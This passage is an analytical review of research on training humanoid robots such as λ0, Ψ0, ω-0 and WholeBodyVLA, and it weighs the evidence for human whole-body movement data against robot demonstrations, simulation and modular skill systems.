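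The comparison with π0.5 doesn't show how much human data contributed either. λ0 beat π0.5 by 9.3 points when both had human demonstrations of the new objects, but it also scored slightly higher when it had no human data, 48.4 against 46.5. Some of its lead on this test may therefore come from something other than human data.

Zheng and colleagues came closer to separating the effects of the data sources in their test of new skills. They trained the robot to fold a shirt using one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. A model that had already gone through both large-scale human pretraining and a smaller stage of matched human and robot recordings succeeded 88% of the time. Versions that skipped either stage failed, so the general human data was necessary in their case. Every version had the 100 human demonstrations, however, so the value of those demonstrations remains unknown too.

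In the September paper, Xu and colleagues use an experiment with new objects to address whether scaling up human data improves transfer. But the experiment only compares training with human data to training without it. Nobody has yet tested whether λ0 would handle new objects better after 500 hours of HumanVerse than after 50.

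## The case for human movement data, and the objections

HumanVerse helped λ0 on four tasks, and in *λ0* the team draws a much broader lesson from this. It presents whole-body recordings of people as a practical source of training data for humanoids in general. The paper does not set out a formal argument, but its reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Robot demonstrations are too scarce and costly to teach humanoids the full range of everyday tasks.
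2. Recordings of people have to cover the whole body to fill this gap.
3. The recordings contain the information a robot needs to do the tasks.
4. Software can convert human movement for a robot's body accurately enough.
5. Developers should therefore train humanoids mainly on whole-body recordings of people.

Because the conclusion includes the word "mainly", someone could reject it and still think that human recordings are worth adding to robot demonstrations. λ0 supports only this weaker view, since it attempted its real-world tasks after training on robot demonstrations of them. Other research groups have built models that don't rely on one or another of the argument's premises, and their results are a good test of it.

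### Is robot data really scarce?

Researchers have far less data from humanoids than from people. Before task-specific training, Ψ0 was trained on 829 hours of data from people working with their hands, but only 31 hours of humanoid demonstrations. *ω-0* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a household dataset with 40.3 hours of robot demonstrations in 24 tasks. By comparison, HumanVerse covers 827 task types.

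Walking makes the shortage worse. A robot that walks up to a table rarely stops in exactly the same place twice, so it sees the objects from a different angle each time. Shi and colleagues found that tasks that involve walking need two to three times as many demonstrations as similar tasks done standing still.

But companies can end the shortage of robot data by paying to collect more. A company with 100 humanoids, each recording for four hours a day, 250 days a year, would collect 100,000 hours in a year, 200 times as much as HumanVerse. Robot collections are already growing, and HIW500 alone is about as long as HumanVerse.

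Faster collection alone is also a weak reason to record people instead of robots. Shi and colleagues describe human recordings as roughly twice as fast to make as robot demonstrations, but their own averages are 39.7 seconds for people and 62.1 for robots, a ratio of 1.6. The time saved depends heavily on the task. People took less than half as long as a teleoperated robot to put a pillow on a bed, but loading a toy into a shopping cart took them 89.9 seconds, compared with 103.5 for the robot. On the laptop and curtain tasks, four human demonstrations were slightly less useful than one from a robot.

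A better defence is that people can record in places where robots rarely go. A person with a camera and trackers can record at home, while 100 robots in a warehouse could produce 100,000 hours of data without a single real kitchen in it. Li and colleagues provide slight evidence that more robot data from the same setting may add little. They pretrained ω-0 on extra robot demonstrations from their dataset, leaving out all the tasks they would test. Its success rate rose from 79.1% to 80.4% with the robot's own camera, and from 81.8% to 82.4% when it could also use a camera in the room. They call this a significant improvement, but it amounts to about one more success in 110 trials, and neither 80.4% nor 82.4% is a possible score with that number of trials. However, they added only tens of hours of data, not tens of thousands.

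### Demonstrations from a simulator

Simulation could make the shortage irrelevant. *GRAIL* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generated more than 20,000 sequences of humanoid movement without steering a robot or putting trackers on anyone.

The researchers start with a 3D scene containing an object and a human figure with the robot's proportions. A video generator turns a picture of the scene into a clip in which, for example, the figure picks up the object. Software then works out the 3D movement of the figure and the object from the clip. This is easier than using an ordinary video because the researchers already know the camera's position, the object's shape and the size of everything in the scene. They convert the movement to the G1 and train controllers based on SONIC to carry it out in simulation. They then use the results to train policies that work from the robot's camera.

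On a real G1, these policies picked up various objects in 84% of trials and climbed stairs in 90%. SONIC's developers had removed stair climbing from their training data, so Xie and colleagues trained the controller further and gave it a map of ground height.

GRAIL is strong evidence against the need for teleoperation, but it still relies on human movement. Xie and colleagues generated videos of people rather than robots because current video generators are better at showing people handle objects, and the software for recovering human movement is more mature. Their method is therefore an alternative to HumanVerse for obtaining human movement. It also avoids much of the body-size problem by giving the human figure the robot's proportions from the start.

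*λ0* mentions another approach, LEGS, which also trains humanoid policies without teleoperation. LEGS uses rules to generate simulated demonstrations and sets them against photorealistic backgrounds.

These methods should work best where a simulator can reproduce the contact between robot and object, which is much easier with a solid box than with wet laundry or a pan of soup. HumanVerse includes cooking and laundry, and recording people is still clearly attractive for those activities. For picking up objects and climbing stairs, a laboratory may not need to record any robot demonstrations, so the claim that they are too costly already matters much less.

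### Do the recordings need legs?

Ψ0 agrees that robot data is scarce, but fills the gap with recordings of human hands. Its backbone was first trained on EgoDex, the collection of table-top work, to predict only the next hand position rather than a whole sequence. One step was enough because this stage was meant to teach the backbone what tasks look like and what instructions mean. The backbone was then trained in the same way on the 31 hours of robot data and frozen, and the action expert was trained on robot data alone.

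They kept the sources apart because people and humanoids differ in speed, dynamics and the number of ways they can move. They think training a single network to imitate both inevitably involves a compromise.

The resulting robot completed 57 of 80 trials in the developers' own tests, compared with 23 for GR00T N1.6 and 19 for π0.5. The eight tasks included filling a bottle at a tap, squatting to put down a lunch bag, and walking over to hand someone a basket.

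Ψ0 weakens the case for λ0 because it had to learn so little about using its legs. Its training data from EgoDex shows people at tables, and its 31 hours of humanoid data contain only upper-body movement. It therefore had to learn when to walk, turn and squat from 80 demonstrations of each task. This was possible because a separate controller, AMO, handles the stepping, and the policy only has to give it eight numbers for posture and walking. If 80 demonstrations per task are enough for this, 500 hours of whole-body recordings seem excessive.

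The developers also tested how much the hand videos contributed, using a task in which the robot put two toys in a box and lifted it. The robot succeeded in two of ten trials without pretraining, six after pretraining on EgoDex, and eight when the backbone had also trained on the humanoid data. It succeeded in nine when the action expert had trained on that data too. With ten trials per version, each increase could be due to chance, but the overall rise from two to nine probably was not.

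λ0's own results point the other way, because HumanVerse added far more than the hand videos. As that comparison also changed how much practice the action expert had, it doesn't settle the matter. The commands themselves provide a better reason to record legs. AMO's eight numbers include nothing that would put one foot on a pedal, so Ψ0 in its original form could carry a bottle to a pedal bin but not open it with its foot. *Being-H0.7* (2026), another model that learns from egocentric video, has the same division on the G1. Its policy moves the arms and hands, and AMO controls the legs and waist.

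Whole-body recordings are useful only if the robot's controller accepts whole-body commands. Even then, they matter most for tasks such as pressing a pedal, shutting a drawer with a knee or wiping a large table while stepping sideways. Hand recordings and a good walking controller may be enough for the many household jobs that consist of walking somewhere, stopping and using the hands.

### Learning movement from unlabelled video

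Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *WholeBodyVLA*, question whether body tracking is necessary. They trained a policy for the AgiBot X2 humanoid on video without movement labels. Software inferred what kind of movement would explain the change from one frame to the next.

The software is a latent action model. An encoder, E, compares a picture o_t with a later one, o_(t+k), and describes the change with a list of numbers, z. The model replaces z with the closest entry, c, in a learned table called a codebook. A decoder, D, then has to reconstruct the later picture from the earlier one and the code:

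z = E(o_t, o_(t+k))

predicted later picture = D(o_t, c)

The code is too small to contain a picture, so it has to capture what changed. If a table grows larger in the video, for instance, the code comes to represent something like a step forward. The researchers train the policy to predict these codes from a picture and an instruction. Later, they train a small additional network on 50 robot demonstrations per task to translate the codes into robot movements.

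A video of a hand and a cup getting closer together is ambiguous, because the person may have reached out or walked forward. The researchers therefore trained separate models for manipulation and walking. The manipulation model learned from AgiBot World, a large set of robot recordings, and the walking model learned from people who wore head cameras as they approached objects. The table gives the average share of steps the robot completed across three tasks.

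| Pretraining | Average score |
|---|---|
| Robot recordings and human walking videos, separate models | 78.0% |
| The same data, one shared model | 66.0% |
| Robot recordings only | 63.3% |
| None | 39.3% |

Human video accounts for 14.7 points of the improvement reported in WholeBodyVLA, from 63.3% to 78.0%. The paper credits it with 38.7 points, the difference between the top and bottom rows of its results table. But the version in the bottom row also lacked pretraining on AgiBot World's robot recordings, which account for much of the rest of the gain.

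The videos also reduced the need for teleoperation. When the robot started from unfamiliar positions, versions of the model pretrained on more than half of the human video did as well after 25 robot demonstrations as versions pretrained on less than a quarter did after 200. This supports the case for human data but weakens the case for trackers, since a camera alone is cheaper and ordinary video is plentiful.

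The robot's commands again limit what it can learn from human movement. WholeBodyVLA can command its walking controller to move forward or back, step sideways, turn, or change height. If the camera view drops because someone bent at the waist, the policy needs to learn only that the robot should get lower, and the controller determines how. This works for loading a box onto a cart, but the policy cannot learn a particular movement of one foot this way.

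### What the recordings leave out

HumanVerse has no record of touch or force. In the essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch, so robots cannot become dexterous by learning from recordings that capture only what the hands look like.

A video of someone opening a tight jar shows their fingers closing on the lid and turning it. If the lid starts to slip, the person feels it and squeezes harder, but their fingers hardly move. A robot that copies the visible movement could put its fingers in the right place and still fail to open the jar.

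Switching to robot demonstrations would not give λ0 touch data, because its G1 receives none either. Robot recordings do contain indirect evidence of force, though. When the G1 lifts something heavy, its arm may sag below its commanded position, and the recorded joint angles will show this. The converted human recordings lack even this evidence, because the simulated robot replays each movement with nothing in its hands.

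Even so, Brooks's objection is easy to overstate. NVIDIA's EgoScale robot did better at delicate tasks, such as using a syringe, when it had more human data, even though that data didn't record touch. But it had also trained on robot demonstrations of each task, which may have taught it how firmly to grip. Future human datasets could also include touch, as EgoExplorer and ACE-Data-0 already do, though a robot would need suitable sensors to make full use of it.

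Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, objects more generally to substitutes for robot data. His essay *Sporks of AGI* (2025) compares them to a spork, which can replace a spoon or a fork but is not very good as either. To train robots on videos of people, developers usually look for movements that work for both human and robot bodies, and try to hide the differences between the two from the model. This limits the robot to what the two have in common. Levine expects the problem to grow as models improve, because a more capable model will be better at distinguishing human data from robot data. Developers will then have to hide more information from it, which wastes some of its ability.

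Physical Intelligence has built its models largely on robot data, so Levine has a stake in the argument, but the difficulty he describes is real. A Revo2 hand cannot reproduce everything human fingers do, and a robot may have useful ways of moving that no person would demonstrate.

λ0 avoids part of this problem through its separate layers for human and robot movements and its last training stage on robot demonstrations alone. The human recordings serve as background knowledge, a use that Levine accepts. The objection applies with more force to the seven zero-shot tests, in which the policies had only human demonstrations of each task. Mean progress there was 62.2%, which includes credit for partly completed tasks.

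Research at Levine's own company suggests that the two kinds of data work well together. Kareer and colleagues found in *Emergence of human to robot transfer in vision-language-action models* (2025) that a model learned much more from human video if it had first trained on sufficiently varied robot data. If the same is true of humanoids, collecting more robot data would make human recordings more useful instead of replacing them. The λ0 team trained in the opposite order, with human data first and robot data last, and the human data still helped.

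### Training on both bodies at once

Shi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that conversion can work well enough for a walking robot. They trained π0.5 on 100 robot demonstrations of each task, recorded in a laboratory, and 300 human demonstrations from homes, shops and outdoor areas. Each training batch mixed the two, which Ψ0's developers advise against. A G1 then placed a pillow on a bed, threw away rubbish, moved a toy between tables and loaded a toy into a cart.

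In the laboratory, adding human data raised the average score from 59% to 78%. The gain was much larger in the places covered by the table, where only people had recorded data. The table's last column and the score for human data alone are calculated from the published results for each step.

| Training data | Average score | Whole task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Robot only | 31% | 12.5% |
| Human only | 71% | 52.5% |
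| Both | 82% | 68.8% |

The 51% improvement in the paper's abstract is a gain of 51 percentage points, from 31% to 82%. Most of that gain came from human data alone, which is impressive given that the researchers had reduced the human movements to changes in wrist position and a few walking commands.

These results call for caution, partly because the combined version trained on four times as many demonstrations as the robot-only one, and the researchers did not test what 300 more robot demonstrations would have achieved. The "new" scenes were also new only to the robot data, since people had already recorded demonstrations in them.

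For rubbish disposal, the researchers ran a stricter test in a place where no human or robot data had been recorded. The score was 57.5% with robot data alone, 75.0% when the 300 human demonstrations came from one place, and 82.5% when they came from three. Adding human data fairly clearly helped, but the benefit of using more places is less clear because the increase from 75.0% to 82.5% came from only three more successful steps out of 40.

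Walking transferred better than handling objects. With human data alone, the G1 completed the first walking stage of every task in all its trials. (According to the paper, the robot-only version nearly always failed at such stages, but in its table that version scores 100% on two of the first four.) The robot grasped the toy for the cart in only 5% of trials with human data alone, 15% with robot data alone and 60% with both. The model evidently learned something useful about the grasp from the human data, but it needed robot demonstrations to make use of it.

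The best mixture of human and robot data varied with the task. For the pillow, which needs only a rough grip, the policy did best with two human examples for every robot example in a batch. For the toy and cart tasks, two robot examples for every human one worked better. Training mainly on human data therefore suited only some of the tasks in this study.

The way Shi and colleagues converted the movements may partly explain the trouble with precise grasps. They did not give the policy the robot's joint positions, because human and robot positions are too different to mix, so the policy had to estimate the angle of the hand from the picture. The λ0 team and Li and colleagues instead replay human movements on a simulated robot, which provides joint positions for the robot's own body. In a test by Li and colleagues, ω-0's success rate fell from 79.1% to 60.9% without joint positions.

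### ω-0 and predicting the next scene

ω-0 has a lot in common with λ0. It drives a G1 by sending motion tokens to SONIC, and it learned from public recordings of people before training on robot demonstrations. The recordings came from Xperience-10M and two smaller collections, ARCTIC and Motion-X. Li and colleagues replayed them through SONIC in simulation and discarded movements that it could not follow, such as martial arts. They then used about 200 robot demonstrations of each test task.

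ω-0 also learns to predict how the scene will change. When the robot reaches into a washing machine, for example, the clothes should soon be in its hand and then outside the drum. The model does not draw this future scene. It predicts a compressed description of the coming pictures, and the part that generates actions can use that description. Training reduces the errors in both:

L = L_action + λ_video · L_video

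The constant λ_video, which is unrelated to the model λ0, sets how much weight scene prediction gets. Without this prediction, ω-0's success rate fell from 79.1% to 64.5%.

A single version of ω-0 attempted 11 household tasks, including mopping a floor, putting a towel in a washing machine and closing a drawer with a knee. It succeeded in 81.8% of trials, but for five of the tasks it used a camera standing in the room. With only the camera on the robot's head, which is the only camera λ0 has, it succeeded in 79.1%.

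These results are strong, but they are weak evidence for the value of human data. Li and colleagues did not report results for a version of ω-0 trained without the human recordings, so the 200 robot demonstrations per task and the scene prediction may explain most of its success. They tested transfer from human demonstrations on just one task, walking to a closet and closing its door. ω-0 shows that a successful humanoid model can include replayed human movement in its training, but λ0's tests with and without HumanVerse are much better evidence that such movement helps.

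### Why 81.8% does not beat 62.5%

ω-0's 81.8% and λ0's 62.5% don't show which robot would do better on the same task, because the two models attempted different tasks, with different hands, objects and training data. One of ω-0's tasks was to put an apple in a basket on a table, which hardly involves the legs, and none of λ0's four tasks is a direct equivalent.

Three older models show how badly such comparisons can go wrong, because several laboratories have tested them.

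| Model | λ0 team, 4 tasks | Ψ0's developers, 8 tasks | Li and colleagues, 11 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ψ0 | 10.0% | 71.3% | 44.5% |
| π0.5 | 40.0% | 23.8% | 27.3% |
| GR00T | 7.5% | 28.8% | 22.7% |

The λ0 team and Ψ0's developers tested GR00T N1.6, while Li and colleagues tested N1.7. Ψ0 scored 71.3% in its developers' laboratory, higher than λ0's 62.5%, but completed only four of 40 trials in the λ0 team's laboratory. π0.5 did worse than Ψ0 in two laboratories and much better in the third.

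Different controllers may explain much of this. The λ0 team adapted Ψ0 to SONIC, whereas Ψ0's developers used AMO, as Li and colleagues apparently did. The amount of training data also differed, with Ψ0's developers using 80 robot demonstrations per task and Li and colleagues about 200. The λ0 team has not published its number. Li and colleagues also ran GR00T without real-time chunking, which ω-0 had.

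Comparisons within one column are more informative, though the laboratory's own model still has an advantage. A shared benchmark would help further. *ζ0* (2026), which adds predictions of the scene and the body's movement to Ψ0 and GR00T N1.7, uses one called HumanoidArena. The benchmark's tasks include opening a door, kicking a football and sitting on a sofa. In the study's own runs, all policies have the same environments, time limits, success criteria and SONIC controller. Researchers could run the same tests on λ0 and ω-0, but they would still have to adapt each model, and the λ0 trials show how much can go wrong at that step.

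### Unitree's model and ready-made skills

Unitree, the maker of the G1, has its own general model for humanoids, UnifoLM-WLA-1.0. The company announced the model's full open-source release on 10 September, according to 凤凰网's *宇树科技开源UnifoLM-WLA-1.0具身基座模型* (2026). Unitree says that this one model handled 64 tasks on real robots, from table-top work to whole-body tasks, and that it works with different end effectors. This is a much wider range than λ0's four real-world tasks, but the announcement gives no success rate for the 64 tasks.

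UnifoLM could be an important test of the argument for human data, but that depends on what it was trained on. In its announcement, Unitree mentions large amounts of general data for perception and understanding but doesn't say how much of the movement data came from people and how much from robots. If nearly all of it came from robots, the model would be evidence that a manufacturer can overcome the shortage of robot demonstrations. If Unitree used ordinary video of people, the model would instead cast doubt on the need for body trackers.

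A general AI model could also direct a humanoid by choosing from skills the robot already has, such as "walk to the table" and "pick up the bottle". The AI model itself would need no movement data. Developers would still have to teach the robot each skill, but they could reuse it in many tasks, so they might be able to collect enough demonstrations without recording human movement on a large scale. Being-0, an earlier system of this type, used OpenAI's GPT-4o with an object detector.

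WholeBodyVLA argues that such systems tend to fail between skills. A robot may walk to the table but stop at an angle from which it can't reach the bottle. The paper's tests included a modular system with separate parts for navigation and manipulation, which averaged 64% on the individual steps, compared with 78% for WholeBodyVLA. The modular system was the strongest competitor, ahead of the two other vision–language–action models, but the 21.3-point lead reported in the abstract is over one of those two models.

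The modular system pushed a cart as reliably as WholeBodyVLA, with 22 successes in 25 trials each, but did much worse at squatting to grasp a box, with 9 successes against 19. General AI models have improved a lot since GPT-4o and should be much better at deciding what the robot should do next. Better decisions would help less with the box, because the robot has to squat, keep its balance and reach at the same time. The robot would need a skill that already combines these movements, and someone would have to provide the data to teach it.
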